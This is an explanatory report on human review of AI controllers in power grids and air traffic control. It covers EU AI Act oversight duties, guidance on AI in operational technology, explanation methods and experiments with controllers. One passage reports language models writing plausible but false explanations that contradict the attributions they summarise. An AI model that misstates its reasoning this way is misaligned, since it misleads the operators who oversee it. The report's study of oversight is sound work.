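The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on human oversight do not yet apply to infrastructure controllers. The Act imposes these duties on *high-risk* systems, including those listed in Annex III. Point 2 of that annex covers critical infrastructure, which the law firm Steptoe summarises as AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A learned controller that protects grid lines from overload could fall under this point, but one that only reduces the cost of pumping water may not. The point does not name air traffic, railways or chemical plants, so the rules for controllers there depend on other parts of the Act and on each sector's laws.

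Two articles concern the reviewer. Article 14 places duties on the *provider*, the company that supplies the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Sterz and colleagues quote the details from the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
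- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A grid company could not meet this requirement by naming the operator on shift as reviewer without giving them the power to refuse an action.

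Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, although a reviewer may need to understand both. In the case of the faulty sensor, an operator who interprets the proposal perfectly will still accept it if nobody can tell that the reading behind it is false. They also find the article vague about how much oversight is enough, which leaves much to technical standards and the courts. On a power grid, using the stop button to halt the controller leaves the line overloaded, so a halt is safe only if something else then reduces the load.

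The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. The obligations in Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which include Articles 14 and 26, now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives the same date. Until then, the two articles do not bind an EU water or power company, but it can use them as a specification to prepare for.

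The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a European Commission page with the text as of 27 July 2026, sets out a right to an explanation but expressly excludes critical-infrastructure systems under point 2 of Annex III. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A household that loses power after an excluded controller proposes cutting its supply therefore cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation, though other EU or national law may entitle it to one.

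Article 86's exception for critical infrastructure does not affect the reviewer, because the article protects people affected by a decision rather than operators. The operator's claim to an understandable proposal comes from Article 14, which has no such exception. The delay to Chapter III does not change the exception in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and excludes these systems whatever its starting date.

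### Joint guidance on operational technology

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises companies that run *operational technology*, which means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the guidance with Australia's cyber security centre, two other US agencies, and agencies from five other countries. According to its disclaimer, all of the guidance is voluntary.

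The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. For a system that only makes recommendations, such as when to service a generator, they suggest putting its recommendations through the company's existing procedure for approving changes, which leaves authority with the people who already have it. The agencies urge more caution with systems that act on equipment directly, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They recommend building in points where a person must step in, triggered, for instance, by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor.

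CISA and its partners also want every AI-enabled process to have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. They advise companies to decide in advance what level of poor performance triggers the return, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI system in their emergency procedures. The agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode manual skills, in which case staff may be too out of practice to take the manual control that the plan relies on. They therefore recommend that staff maintain these skills and learn to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses.

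Authority can also depend on a contract with the vendor. The guidance advises infrastructure companies to specify when they can switch AI features on and off, and to keep that control themselves. A shift supervisor may have the company's permission to suspend a controller but be unable to act on it if only the vendor can disable the controller. Companies should also ask vendors to tell them about any sign that a system can give improper advice. Such warnings can alert operators to problems with the controller that they could not detect from any single proposal.

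For auditors, the agencies recommend logging inputs, outputs and times, and giving the AI system its own identity in the log, separate from any human user's. Otherwise an investigator might not be able to tell whether the controller or the operator issued a command. The agencies also encourage companies to explore explainable AI, but note that its tools are designed to help developers and that whether they are adequate for operational technology is an open question. In EASA's terms, the existing tools provide development explainability, and a company that wants a human to approve actions in a control room also needs operational explainability.

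### Binding duties for North American grid operators

In North America, the existing duties fall on the people who run the grid, whatever software they use. NERC's mandatory reliability standard PER-003 requires the organisations that run the high-voltage grid in real time to staff their real-time operating positions with NERC-certified operators. An engineer without a certificate could advise the operator about a controller's proposal but could not take over the position. The certificate shows that its holder is competent to operate a grid but does not by itself show that they can judge a learned controller, so a company that makes its operators reviewers has to train them to do so.

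NERC standards also require transmission operators and the coordinators above them to assess the grid's reliability every 30 minutes, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Part of that assessment is *contingency analysis*, which calculates whether the grid would survive the loss of another component. If a line can bear its overload for only 15 minutes, the last required assessment may date from before the overload began. The reviewer therefore needs a fresh calculation for the proposed action, even if the control room has met the 30-minute rule.

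Unlike these standards, NERC's white paper on artificial intelligence in real-time operations is advice, so departing from it does not in itself violate a reliability standard.

### The objection that the reviewer is only nominal

A company can formally meet a requirement for human approval without gaining any protection from it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this *fictional human oversight*, where the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge independently in practice. Under pressure from the organisation, reviewers can end up confirming actions rather than assessing them. A log full of approvals is then evidence that a person approved each action, but little evidence that anyone could have stopped a bad one.

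Kasneci and Kasneci make this argument in a perspective piece that draws on earlier research and does not estimate how common the problem is, but it applies readily to control rooms. On the line with the 10-minute limit, for example, even an expert, attentive operator's approval is nominal, because a rejection comes too late to use the fallback.

Some critics doubt that better conditions would solve the problem. As Sterz and colleagues recount, these critics argue that companies often introduce AI because human experts make mistakes, then appoint the same experts to catch the AI's mistakes. People also accept wrong outputs too readily and sometimes override correct ones. One proposal is therefore to require evidence that people can oversee a particular system before any rule relies on them to do so. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that the research is mixed, but cite cases in which people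 did find errors in automated systems. They see this as a reason to work out when oversight succeeds.

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a reviewer must meet to be effective. The reviewer needs *causal power*, meaning the ability to take an action that changes the outcome, and *epistemic access*, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to choose that action. The reviewer also needs *self-control*, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine, and *fitting intentions*, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. On that view, a company cannot fairly blame an operator for approving a harmful action if the operator had no real chance of stopping it. They caution that legal responsibility may follow different rules.

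Kasneci and Kasneci's reply is more practical. They recommend that companies:

- set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions;
- give reviewers the primary evidence as well as the system's account of it;
- define how a reviewer overrides the system or passes a case to someone else;
- name one person responsible for the safety of the whole deployed system;
- fix in advance the failures that will lead to its withdrawal.

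They would also check whether the review works, for instance by measuring how often reviewers catch deliberately inserted errors. The approval rate alone isn't enough to tell. Reviewers may approve nearly everything because the controller is excellent or because they have stopped examining its actions.

Not all of these conditions require more time from the operator. A minimum review time does, and a fast process may not allow one. Direct access to line measurements, or a named engineer who must respond to reported faults, takes little of the operator's time during an emergency. Reviewers who refuse an action also need protection. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability can make reviewers more careful, but that those who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass if they expect trouble justifying themselves.

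A reviewer's authority therefore depends on what a rejection requires of them as well as on whether the procedure permits it. If the operator of the overloaded line can start the change in generation at once and record the reasons later, they can use the full seven minutes before the rejection deadline to judge the proposal. If they need the supervisor's consent to reject the proposal but not to accept it, acceptance is the only decision they can make alone.

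## Choosing the explanation the reviewer sees

The operator of the overloaded line has at most seven minutes to reject the proposed switching, and so has little time to read. Designers can choose among four main types of explanation. A *feature attribution* ranks the controller's inputs by how much they influenced its choice. A *consequence explanation* predicts the state of the grid after the action. A *contrastive explanation* gives the reason the controller chose this action over another. An *option comparison* lists the evidence for and against several actions. The proposed switching has a hidden risk that only some of these explanations would reveal.

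### Which inputs influenced the choice

Many feature attributions use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the result of a joint effort fairly among the players. For a learned controller, the players are its inputs and the result is the probability it gives to the proposed action. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the formula for the share of input i:

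φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (|F| − |C| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

F is the set of all inputs, and the sum runs over every group C that leaves out input i. v(C) is the probability of the action when the controller receives only the inputs in C, so the last bracket is the change in probability when input i is added. The fraction weights these changes so that φᵢ is their average over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

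Suppose the controller has only two inputs, the load on the overloaded line and the load on a neighbouring line. It gives the switching action a probability of 0.10 when it receives neither value, 0.50 with only the first, 0.20 with only the second, and 0.90 with both. The overloaded line's load adds 0.40 if the controller receives it first (0.50 − 0.10) and 0.70 if it receives it second (0.90 − 0.20), so its Shapley value is the average, 0.55. The neighbouring line's load adds 0.10 if received first and 0.40 if received second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the probability with both loads and the probability with neither.

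A neural network cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap, usually by averaging over values from past data. If it draws those values without regard to the known inputs, it may create combinations of loads that could never occur on the grid. The number of input groups also doubles with each added input, so a controller with 37 inputs has more than 137 billion groups. In practice, the software estimates the explanation's values from a small sample of these groups.

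Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behaviour from its outcomes, such as the reward it later collects, and argue that earlier Shapley methods did not explain outcomes. The example above explains behaviour. An operator who sees 0.55 for the overloaded line and 0.25 for its neighbour knows what influenced the controller, but not what will happen to either line after the switching.

### What the action would do

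A consequence explanation comes from a simulator, which applies the proposed action to a model of the current grid, calculates the new power flows and displays them. Fuxjäger and colleagues' prototype works this way, as does the assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), which produces its recommendations in under a second.

The simulation predicts that the switching will reduce the load on the overloaded line from 112% to 94% of its rating. That figure alone would give the operator good reason to accept. But a grid also has to survive the loss of any one component, so the software repeats the calculation with each nearby line out of service. The switching works by moving power onto a neighbouring line. If that line then fails, much of the power comes back and the load on the first line rises to 118%, which is worse than the present overload.

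The feature attribution does not show this, although it lists the neighbour's load. The value of 0.25 means that the neighbour's present load affected the controller's choice. The 118% belongs to a state the grid has not entered, so it is not one of the controller's inputs and cannot appear in a ranking of them. A consequence explanation shows it only if the display includes the failure cases. An explanation that stopped at 94% would mislead the reviewer as much as the attribution does, and would probably be more persuasive.

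A consequence explanation gives no evidence about the controller's reasons, because it would be the same whichever controller had proposed the action. In the faulty-sensor case, the false reading would also mislead the simulator, but an attribution could point to the neighbour's load as a reading worth checking. A control room could therefore show the predicted loads at the top of the screen and the two or three most influential inputs below them.

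### Layered explanations for safe reinforcement learning

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the decisions of a *shield*, software that blocks actions that are too risky. They divide the explanation into three layers so that the reader can stop once they know enough.

The shield needs a model of the world that gives the probability of each next state s′ after an action a in state s. From this it calculates the risk of breaking a safety rule within the next h steps:

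risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over all possible next states, and the calculation assumes that the controller takes the safest available action from then on. An action is safe if its risk is no higher than a limit ε that the user sets. A state is *safe* if all its actions are safe, *critical* if only some are, *dangerous* if none are, and *unsafe* if the system has already broken the rule.

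The first layer is a decision tree that sorts states into these four categories. The second is a smaller tree that shows which actions the shield allows in states like the current one. If the user asks why the shield blocked a particular action, the third layer shows a tree of what could follow from that action.

Rieder and colleagues illustrate this with a car 4 metres from an obstacle. The first tree classifies the state as critical because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The second allows only braking, because the distance is under 5 metres. The third shows that if the car keeps its speed, it will be 2 metres from the obstacle at the next step, and even braking from there will end in a collision. In a test on a simulated frozen lake, where each move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction, the third tree's justification for blocking a move was a list of paths into a hole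 with a total probability of 0.08, above the limit of 0.075.

The layers replace one large tree with much smaller ones. For a three-lane highway on which the car could change speed, the shield had 232,216 entries, and a single tree covering them all had 555 nodes. The first-layer tree had 57 nodes, and the second-layer trees averaged 45. Rieder and colleagues used tree size as their measure of explainability and left a study with human readers for later. They tested the method on the frozen lake, highway driving and aircraft taxiing. A power grid has far more possible states than these, and the method needs a model that covers the states relevant to safety.

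These trees explain why the shield allows or blocks an action, but not why the learned policy chose one allowed action over another.

For the overloaded line, a tree of consequences could have one branch where the neighbouring line stays in service and the load is 94%, and another where it fails and the load is 118%. The way engineers write the safety rule determines whether the operator sees this tree. If the neighbouring line has a 0.1% chance of failing in the next hour and the limit is 1%, the shield classifies the switching as safe and produces no third layer. Grid operators plan for the loss of any single component, however unlikely, so the rule would have to require that the grid survive each of these losses.

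### Why this action and not another

A *counterfactual* is a contrastive explanation that describes a similar situation in which the controller would have acted differently. For the overloaded line, it might read: "The controller would have changed generation instead if the neighbouring line had been above 85% of its rating. It is now at 80%." The operator learns that the choice depends on the neighbouring line and that a small change there would reverse it. This is a good reason to examine that line more closely, although the explanation still omits the 118%.

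*STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) presents a method that finds the smallest changes to a state that would alter the action, and the surrounding region of states in which the action stays the same. Because the method searches the policy itself, it avoids the problem in Dmitruka and Freivalds' experiment, where a decision tree that imitated the network relied on different inputs than the network did. The search requires discrete state values, but line loads vary continuously.

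Counterfactuals can take a long time to generate. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, compared four methods on a simulated bike-sharing network with five stations. Three methods searched through possible sequences of actions and averaged 35, 71 and 191 seconds per explanation. The fourth took less than a millisecond after about 16 hours of training, but only 82% of its counterfactuals were possible. The rest broke basic constraints, such as a station's capacity. On a grid, the equivalent would be a set of line loads that no pattern of generation and consumption could produce.

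Times on a real grid would differ, but these show how much explanation time matters for the 15-minute line. If the review takes three minutes and the fallback takes eight, an explanation that takes 191 seconds leaves 49 seconds to spare, while one that takes 20 seconds leaves 3 minutes 40 seconds. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini, in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, list counterfactuals for grid controllers as future work and call explainability an open challenge.

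### Comparing several options

A designer can also answer "why not another action?" by showing what the other actions would do. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes *evaluative AI*, a form of decision support that gives people evidence for and against the possibilities they are considering and need not recommend any of them. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) built a version in *Towards the New XAI* that uses *weight of evidence*, a measure of how much more likely an observation would be if a hypothesis were true than if it were false. The result can count for or against the hypothesis. People made more accurate decisions with this version than with recommendations.

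For the overloaded line, with more invented figures, the comparison could look like this:

| | Do nothing | Proposed switching | Change generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load on the line | 112% | 94% | 90% |
| Load if the neighbouring line then fails | 124% | 118% | 99% |
| Time to take effect | None | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Extra cost | None | Almost none | €20,000 |

The switching is better than doing nothing even if the neighbour fails, so the 118% figure alone is not a reason to reject it. But changing generation is the only option that keeps the line within its rating in both cases. The operator might decide that this is worth €20,000, or switch first for quick relief and then change generation. With a single proposal to accept or reject, the operator would have to think of these alternatives and simulate them without help.

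The comparison can still mislead, because the person or system that chooses its columns may leave out relevant information. It also takes longer to read than a single proposal. Both problems shaped the design of a comparison tool already used in a control room.

### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions, TenneT's optimiser for next-day switching plans, gives operators a set of plans with the advantages and disadvantages of each. Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, classify it as evaluative AI and argue that this approach reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

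Viebahn and colleagues designed the first version for part of the Dutch 110 kV grid, where new solar parks have changed the usual direction of power flows. The tool scores each plan on five objectives:

- low line loads with every component in service (N-0 in grid engineers' notation);
- low line loads after the loss of any one component (N-1);
- few times of day at which switching takes place;
- few open busbar couplers, the switches that join the busbars within a substation;
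- few switching operations between one layout and the next.

To find the plans, the software first quickly approximates the flows for every permitted layout at every time step. It keeps a selection of layouts that stay within security limits for long periods. It then draws many random sets of weights for the objectives and, for each set, finds the sequences of layouts with the best total score over the day. This produces far too many plans to read, so the software groups similar ones and picks representatives from each group, such as the best plan for each objective. Finally, the control room's existing simulator recalculates the flows for the chosen plans in full.

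The operator sees a summary table of the plans. For each time step, the table shows the highest load with and without a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loads above warning thresholds. The default plan, with all couplers closed, appears alongside the others. If a plan looks promising, the operator can open a table of the individual failure cases and then a drawing of the switches to change. For a plan like the proposed switching, the summary would show both the 94% and the 118%, the second probably in red.

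The first deployed version of the tool is simpler than this design. Calculating new plans every day made operators wait too long, and they had to study each unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they could use it. TenneT therefore gave them a fixed shortlist. Each day the software calculates how the listed plans would perform under the new forecast, while a separate search looks for better plans using past days. The developers update the list less often, for example once a month, after evaluating new plans with the operators. Familiar plans are quicker to judge, but on an unusual day the best plan may not be on the list.

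Viebahn and colleagues report that relatively simple plans often reduced the load on congested lines by 10–20%. This was an early result, and they left a systematic analysis of many congested days for a later article. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, the tool still lacks uncertainty estimates, and operators cannot enter their own plan to compare with the listed ones.

GridOptions is a planning tool, but the overloaded line is an emergency. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, observed TenneT operators in two sessions and concluded that they need different support for day-ahead planning and real-time work. A day ahead, forecasts are uncertain and operators have time to explore several scenarios, while in real time the problem is clear and they need one workable plan quickly. For a sudden outage, Koster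 and colleagues propose that the operator narrow the search, for instance to one region and to under five minutes, before the software presents its results with their trade-offs. Operators have not yet tested this design. For the overloaded line, it suggests comparing two or three actions rather than 20 or 30.

### Turning attributions into text

A list of Shapley values means little to most operators, so some designers have a language model turn it into sentences. *XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) does this for a learned controller that keeps voltages within limits on a simulated distribution network. The network has 33 buses, the points where lines, loads and equipment connect. The controller takes 37 inputs, which are the voltage at each bus and the state of four devices. It can switch two capacitor banks, which raise the voltage near them, and adjust two transformers.

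For each action, the software estimates the Shapley values from 80 samples and selects the three inputs with the largest values. It gives a language model these inputs, the voltages, the chosen action and a description of the network, its devices and the voltage limits. The model writes a short text that describes the situation, justifies the action, predicts its effect and names the buses to watch. The text combines an attribution with a consequence explanation, but the language model writes the prediction without simulating the action.

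The texts scored an average of 4.13 out of 5 for quality over 30 scenarios, compared with 3.09 for sentences from a fixed template and 2.46 for the bare numbers. GPT-4o-mini, a language model, gave all of these scores, based on accuracy, actionability, completeness and conciseness. According to the paper's description of the method, GPT-4o-mini also wrote the texts, although a later part gives GPT-4 as the default. No operator or other person rated the texts, so the scores are weak evidence that they would help in a control room.

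The paper's other headline figure, a causal faithfulness of 0.81, comes from the physical model. The researchers changed the load at one of the three most influential buses to bring its voltage closer to normal, then recalculated the flows through the whole network. They counted the attribution as faithful if the controller then chose a different action. Averaged over the three buses, the action changed in 81% of tests under critical load, the heaviest of four levels. The figure was 52% under light load and 66% overall.

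### Why a convincing explanation can be unfaithful

A language model that turns attributions into text has to connect the numbers to the action using general knowledge, which may have nothing to do with how the controller works. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examines such texts about people's credit, jobs and exam results. The most common error was a *plausible falsehood*, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the Shapley values. For example, having no checking account sounds bad for a credit application, so a language model might describe it as a risk even when it counted in the applicant's favour. The study attributes these errors to the language model either following its prior expectations instead of the data or misstating the facts to justify the decision.

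*XRL-LLM* appears to make a plausible but false claim about the grid. To illustrate what the network description makes possible, it says a capacitor bank at Bus 24 would help with low voltage at Bus 17 because Bus 24 is downstream of Bus 17. In the standard layout of this 33-bus test network, the two buses are on separate branches. The explanation sounds right to anyone without the network diagram, and the language model that scores the texts might not detect the discrepancy either.

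Quality ratings do not solve this problem. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, generated texts about forecasts of a household's electricity use, with a method that had earned high quality scores in earlier work. Language models standing in for human readers were no more accurate with the texts than without them at any of five tasks, and seemed to become worse at recognising when unusual inputs had made a forecast unreliable.

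### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The usual test changes the inputs and compares the controller's response with the one the attribution predicts. A common measure is *infidelity*, for which *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the formula:

infidelity = E[ (φ · I − [f(x) − f(x − I)])² ]

I is the amount by which the test lowers each input, f is the controller's score for the action, and φ is the attribution, which gives the expected effect of each input per unit. The first term is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, the square bracket contains the actual drop, and E is the average over many changes. Suppose an attribution assigns 0.02 to each percentage point of load on the overloaded line. If the test lowers the load by 10 points, the predicted drop is 0.20. If the score falls by only 0.05, the squared error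 is 0.0225. A faithful attribution has an average close to zero.

The result depends on which changes the tester makes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that small random changes to all inputs test robustness to noise, while large changes to a few inputs test the effect of missing information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) describes earlier work in which the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the value that replaced the deleted inputs. Altered inputs may also be unlike anything in the controller's training, so its output may change because the situation is unfamiliar and not because that input is missing. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats such scores as one piece of evidence, not a definitive measure.

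On a grid, changing one line's load while holding the others fixed usually creates an impossible state. Jadhav and colleagues avoid this by changing the load at a bus and recalculating every voltage. Engineers can also design realistic test cases by hand. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) does this for an industrial compressed-air system, for example by trying different pressures while the forecast demand rises.

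A physical test can't fully isolate the selected bus, because changing the load there also changes the voltages at neighbouring buses. A different action therefore does not prove that the selected bus was the cause. Jadhav and colleagues also moved each voltage towards normal. Under light load the voltages were already close to normal, so smaller changes may partly explain the lower figure of 52%. They report no test with randomly chosen buses, which would show how often any change in load alters the action. But in a separate comparison, two other attribution methods scored 0.53 and 0.46 overall, against 0.65 for Shapley values, which suggests that the choice of buses matters.

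Their test also covers only the attribution. The language model could misstate a faithful attribution or predict the wrong effect on voltage, and the score would still be 0.81. Testing the text would require comparing each statement in it with the attribution and a simulation of the action.

An attribution can pass the test and still not show the 118%. The consequence explanation does show it, but needs a different check. Engineers can compare the predicted 94% with the load measured after the switching. They can rarely do this for the 118%, because the neighbouring line seldom fails. They have to check that figure against a second simulator or records of similar failures.

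## What experiments show about explanations and reviewers' decisions

Even a faithful explanation might improve the decision of the operator of the overloaded line, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Finding out which takes experiments with people, and most of these come from air traffic control. A typical experiment simulates a *conflict*, in which two aircraft would pass too close to each other if neither changed course. Aircraft must usually stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Software proposes a solution, such as a turn for one of the aircraft, and an air traffic controller decides whether to use it.

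The experiments measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. *Acceptance* is how often people follow the advice. *Understanding* is how well they know what the advice would do and why the software gave it. Researchers usually measure understanding by asking people whether they understand, so the answers also reflect confidence. *Discrimination* is how well people tell good advice from bad, and a reviewer is a useful safeguard only if they can do this.

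Explanations can lead operators to accept more proposals while making them worse at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Suppose an operator without explanations accepts 80 of 100 sound proposals and 4 of 10 unsound ones. With explanations, the operator accepts 95 of the sound proposals and 8 of the unsound ones. Total acceptances rise from 84 to 103 out of 110, but the number of unsound proposals accepted doubles. An experiment that used only the 100 sound proposals would detect the rise in acceptance but not the additional unsound proposals accepted.

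### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The European project MUFASA tested whether air traffic controllers prefer advice that resembles their own way of working, which researchers call *conformal* advice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, recorded how 16 professional controllers solved conflicts, then disguised the recordings as advice from software and showed them to the controllers. The controllers accepted conformal advice more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster. Even so, they rejected their own solutions in 61 of 256 cases (23.8%), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project.

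An air traffic conflict usually has several safe solutions, so a human controller can reject one because they prefer another that day. If operators rejected a quarter of a learned controller's proposals, a company could therefore not infer that a quarter were unsound.

*An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, the follow-up by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tested whether controllers had rejected advice because they were inconsistent, because they distrusted advice from a machine, or because the display told them too little. Fourteen Swedish controllers took part, five experienced and nine in training. In the first week, each controller solved the same right-angle conflict four times, with other traffic scenes in between to disguise the repetition. In the third week, they saw it again with advice based either on their own solutions or on a colleague's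 different but acceptable one.

How consistent the controllers were depended on what counted as the same solution. Under one definition, all that mattered was whether the controller steered the first aircraft they handled behind the other or in front of it. Seven controllers consistently steered it behind, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. Under a stricter definition, which required turning the same aircraft to the right every time, only three were consistent. Software that learns a person's habits could therefore copy a detail the person doesn't care about and miss one that matters to them. MUFASA had used a mixture of exact replays and averages of a controller's past solutions, so in some of the 61 rejections, the controller may have rejected a solution they had never used in exactly that form.

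To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers that some of the advice came from a colleague and the rest from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals, which left almost no rejections to compare. In a questionnaire, they rated the supposedly human advice as safer and closer to their own solutions, although the solutions were identical. Two controllers reported accepting advice they disagreed with, and one said they had no reason to distrust the suggestions.

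The nine trainees compared two displays, one showing which headings were free of conflict at the aircraft's current speed and the other showing this for every possible speed. They accepted 26 of 36 proposals (72.2%), with no difference between the displays, although they reported that the fuller display made the reasons for a solution easier to understand. They accepted 14 of 18 conformal proposals and 12 of 18 others, a difference of only two decisions. Neither display showed why the software had chosen one solution over another.

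Inconsistency therefore remains a plausible reason for many of MUFASA's rejections, but the follow-up was too small to rule out the other two.

### Personal, group and optimised advice

A later European project, MAHALO, tested advice from trained models. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed results from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, after excluding two whose data contained errors. In a preliminary session, each controller solved 36 conflicts: six traffic scenes, each repeated six times. Four to six weeks later, they supervised software that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever it detected a conflict.

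The advice had three degrees of conformance. *Personal* advice imitated the individual controller, and *group* advice came from a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. *Optimised* advice was designed to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of controllers' preferences. It came from a reinforcement learner that adjusted a conventional avoidance formula, for example by choosing how far apart the aircraft should pass.

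The advice also had three levels of *transparency*, the amount of information given about the reasons for it. The lowest level showed only a line for the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict, and the highest added text that included the distance at which the aircraft would pass. Each controller completed 18 runs, covering two traffic scenes in all nine combinations.

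Instead of a simple yes or no, the controllers had a graded set of responses:

- *accept*: carry out the advice as given;
- *nudge*: keep the turn but alter the heading slightly, for instance by five degrees;
- *adjust*: turn the same aircraft the other way;
- *change*: have the same aircraft climb or descend instead of turning;
- *reject*: discard the advice, which also allowed the controller to act on the other aircraft.

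Only the Swedish controllers could reject a solution. The scale distinguishes reviewers who would change a detail from those who want a different solution, which an acceptance rate alone does not.

Westin and colleagues planned to train a separate neural network for each person, but six solutions to each conflict were too few for the networks to learn reliably. A few controllers solved a conflict the same way every time, but most varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and how far apart the aircraft passed, so their examples were inconsistent. The researchers instead looked for consistent patterns in each person's solutions and based the personal advice on those. The group network had far more data, with 720 solutions in Italy and 1,296 in Sweden, where the researchers combined the Swedish and Italian solutions. Personal models would be at least as hard to train for a power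 grid if an operator seldom sees the same overload six times.

The results for conformance conflicted. In one Italian scene, controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal or group advice. When the display showed only the heading, they also rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the advice meant to imitate them. In one Swedish scene, controllers agreed least with the optimised advice. In the other, they preferred both personal and optimised advice to group advice.

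The optimised advice differed between the two countries. In Italy, it came early and aimed for the aircraft to pass 6.6 or 7.7 nautical miles apart, depending on the scene. In Sweden, it came later and aimed for about 10.5 nautical miles, more than twice the required minimum. The data support the claim that controllers respond better to advice whose safety margin is close to the one they would choose. This is narrower than Westin and colleagues' conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable.

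### What added detail does

Transparency had no significant main effect on any of MAHALO's measures. Where there was a trend, agreement fell as detail increased. In one Italian scene, more detail raised agreement with the group advice but lowered it for the personal and optimised advice, a statistically significant interaction (p = 0.011).

Westin and colleagues suggest that the added detail showed controllers how far apart the aircraft would pass, which made it easier to see when the advice differed from their own preference. To explore this, they split each country's controllers into halves by how close their usual passing distance was to the one in the optimised advice. In the second Italian scene, with full detail, the half whose preference was close changed the distance by a median of 0 nautical miles, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57. The corresponding medians in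 the second Swedish scene were 1.05 and 3.24.

The evidence for this pattern is suggestive but weak. Each half had only seven or nine controllers. Comparing the halves on all seven measures, in every combination of country, scene and level of detail, takes 84 tests, and about four of those would be significant by chance. The paper lists 11 significant differences, one of them in the opposite direction.

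Earlier work at Delft University of Technology also found that transparency had no general effect on acceptance. *Effects of Transparency on the Acceptance of Automated Resolution Advisories* (Goritzlehner, Borst and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of 12 aerospace students in which the effect of transparency depended on the geometry of the conflict. A 2019 experiment at Delft divided 16 participants between a display that stated the variables the automation used in its reasoning and one that let people infer them. Acceptance, workload and frustration did not differ significantly, but the group that saw the variables received more short-term collision alerts. Neither group made full use of the option to preview the software's solution beside their own.

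The ARTIMATION project found that people preferred the display with the least explanation. In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues tested 21 participants, about half experts and half students at the end of their training. The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, keeps mostly the best and recombines them. The algorithm contained no learned policy. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds and then drew the solution they wanted.

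Participants saw the algorithm's proposal in three forms. The "black box" showed the new routes and the instructions to give each aircraft. The heat map added the other routes that the algorithm had explored, with safe areas in green and dangerous ones in red. The storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last moment the controller could act.

Participants reported understanding the black box better than the storyboard (p = 0.030) and found it more acceptable than the other two displays. Trust did not differ significantly among the three. In the final discussion, every expert preferred the black box, mainly because it was simple and let them decide faster. Some students liked the heat map because it let them take into account factors the algorithm might not have considered, such as turbulence. Similarly, a grid operator who knows about a nearby storm could use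 a display of alternatives to take it into account.

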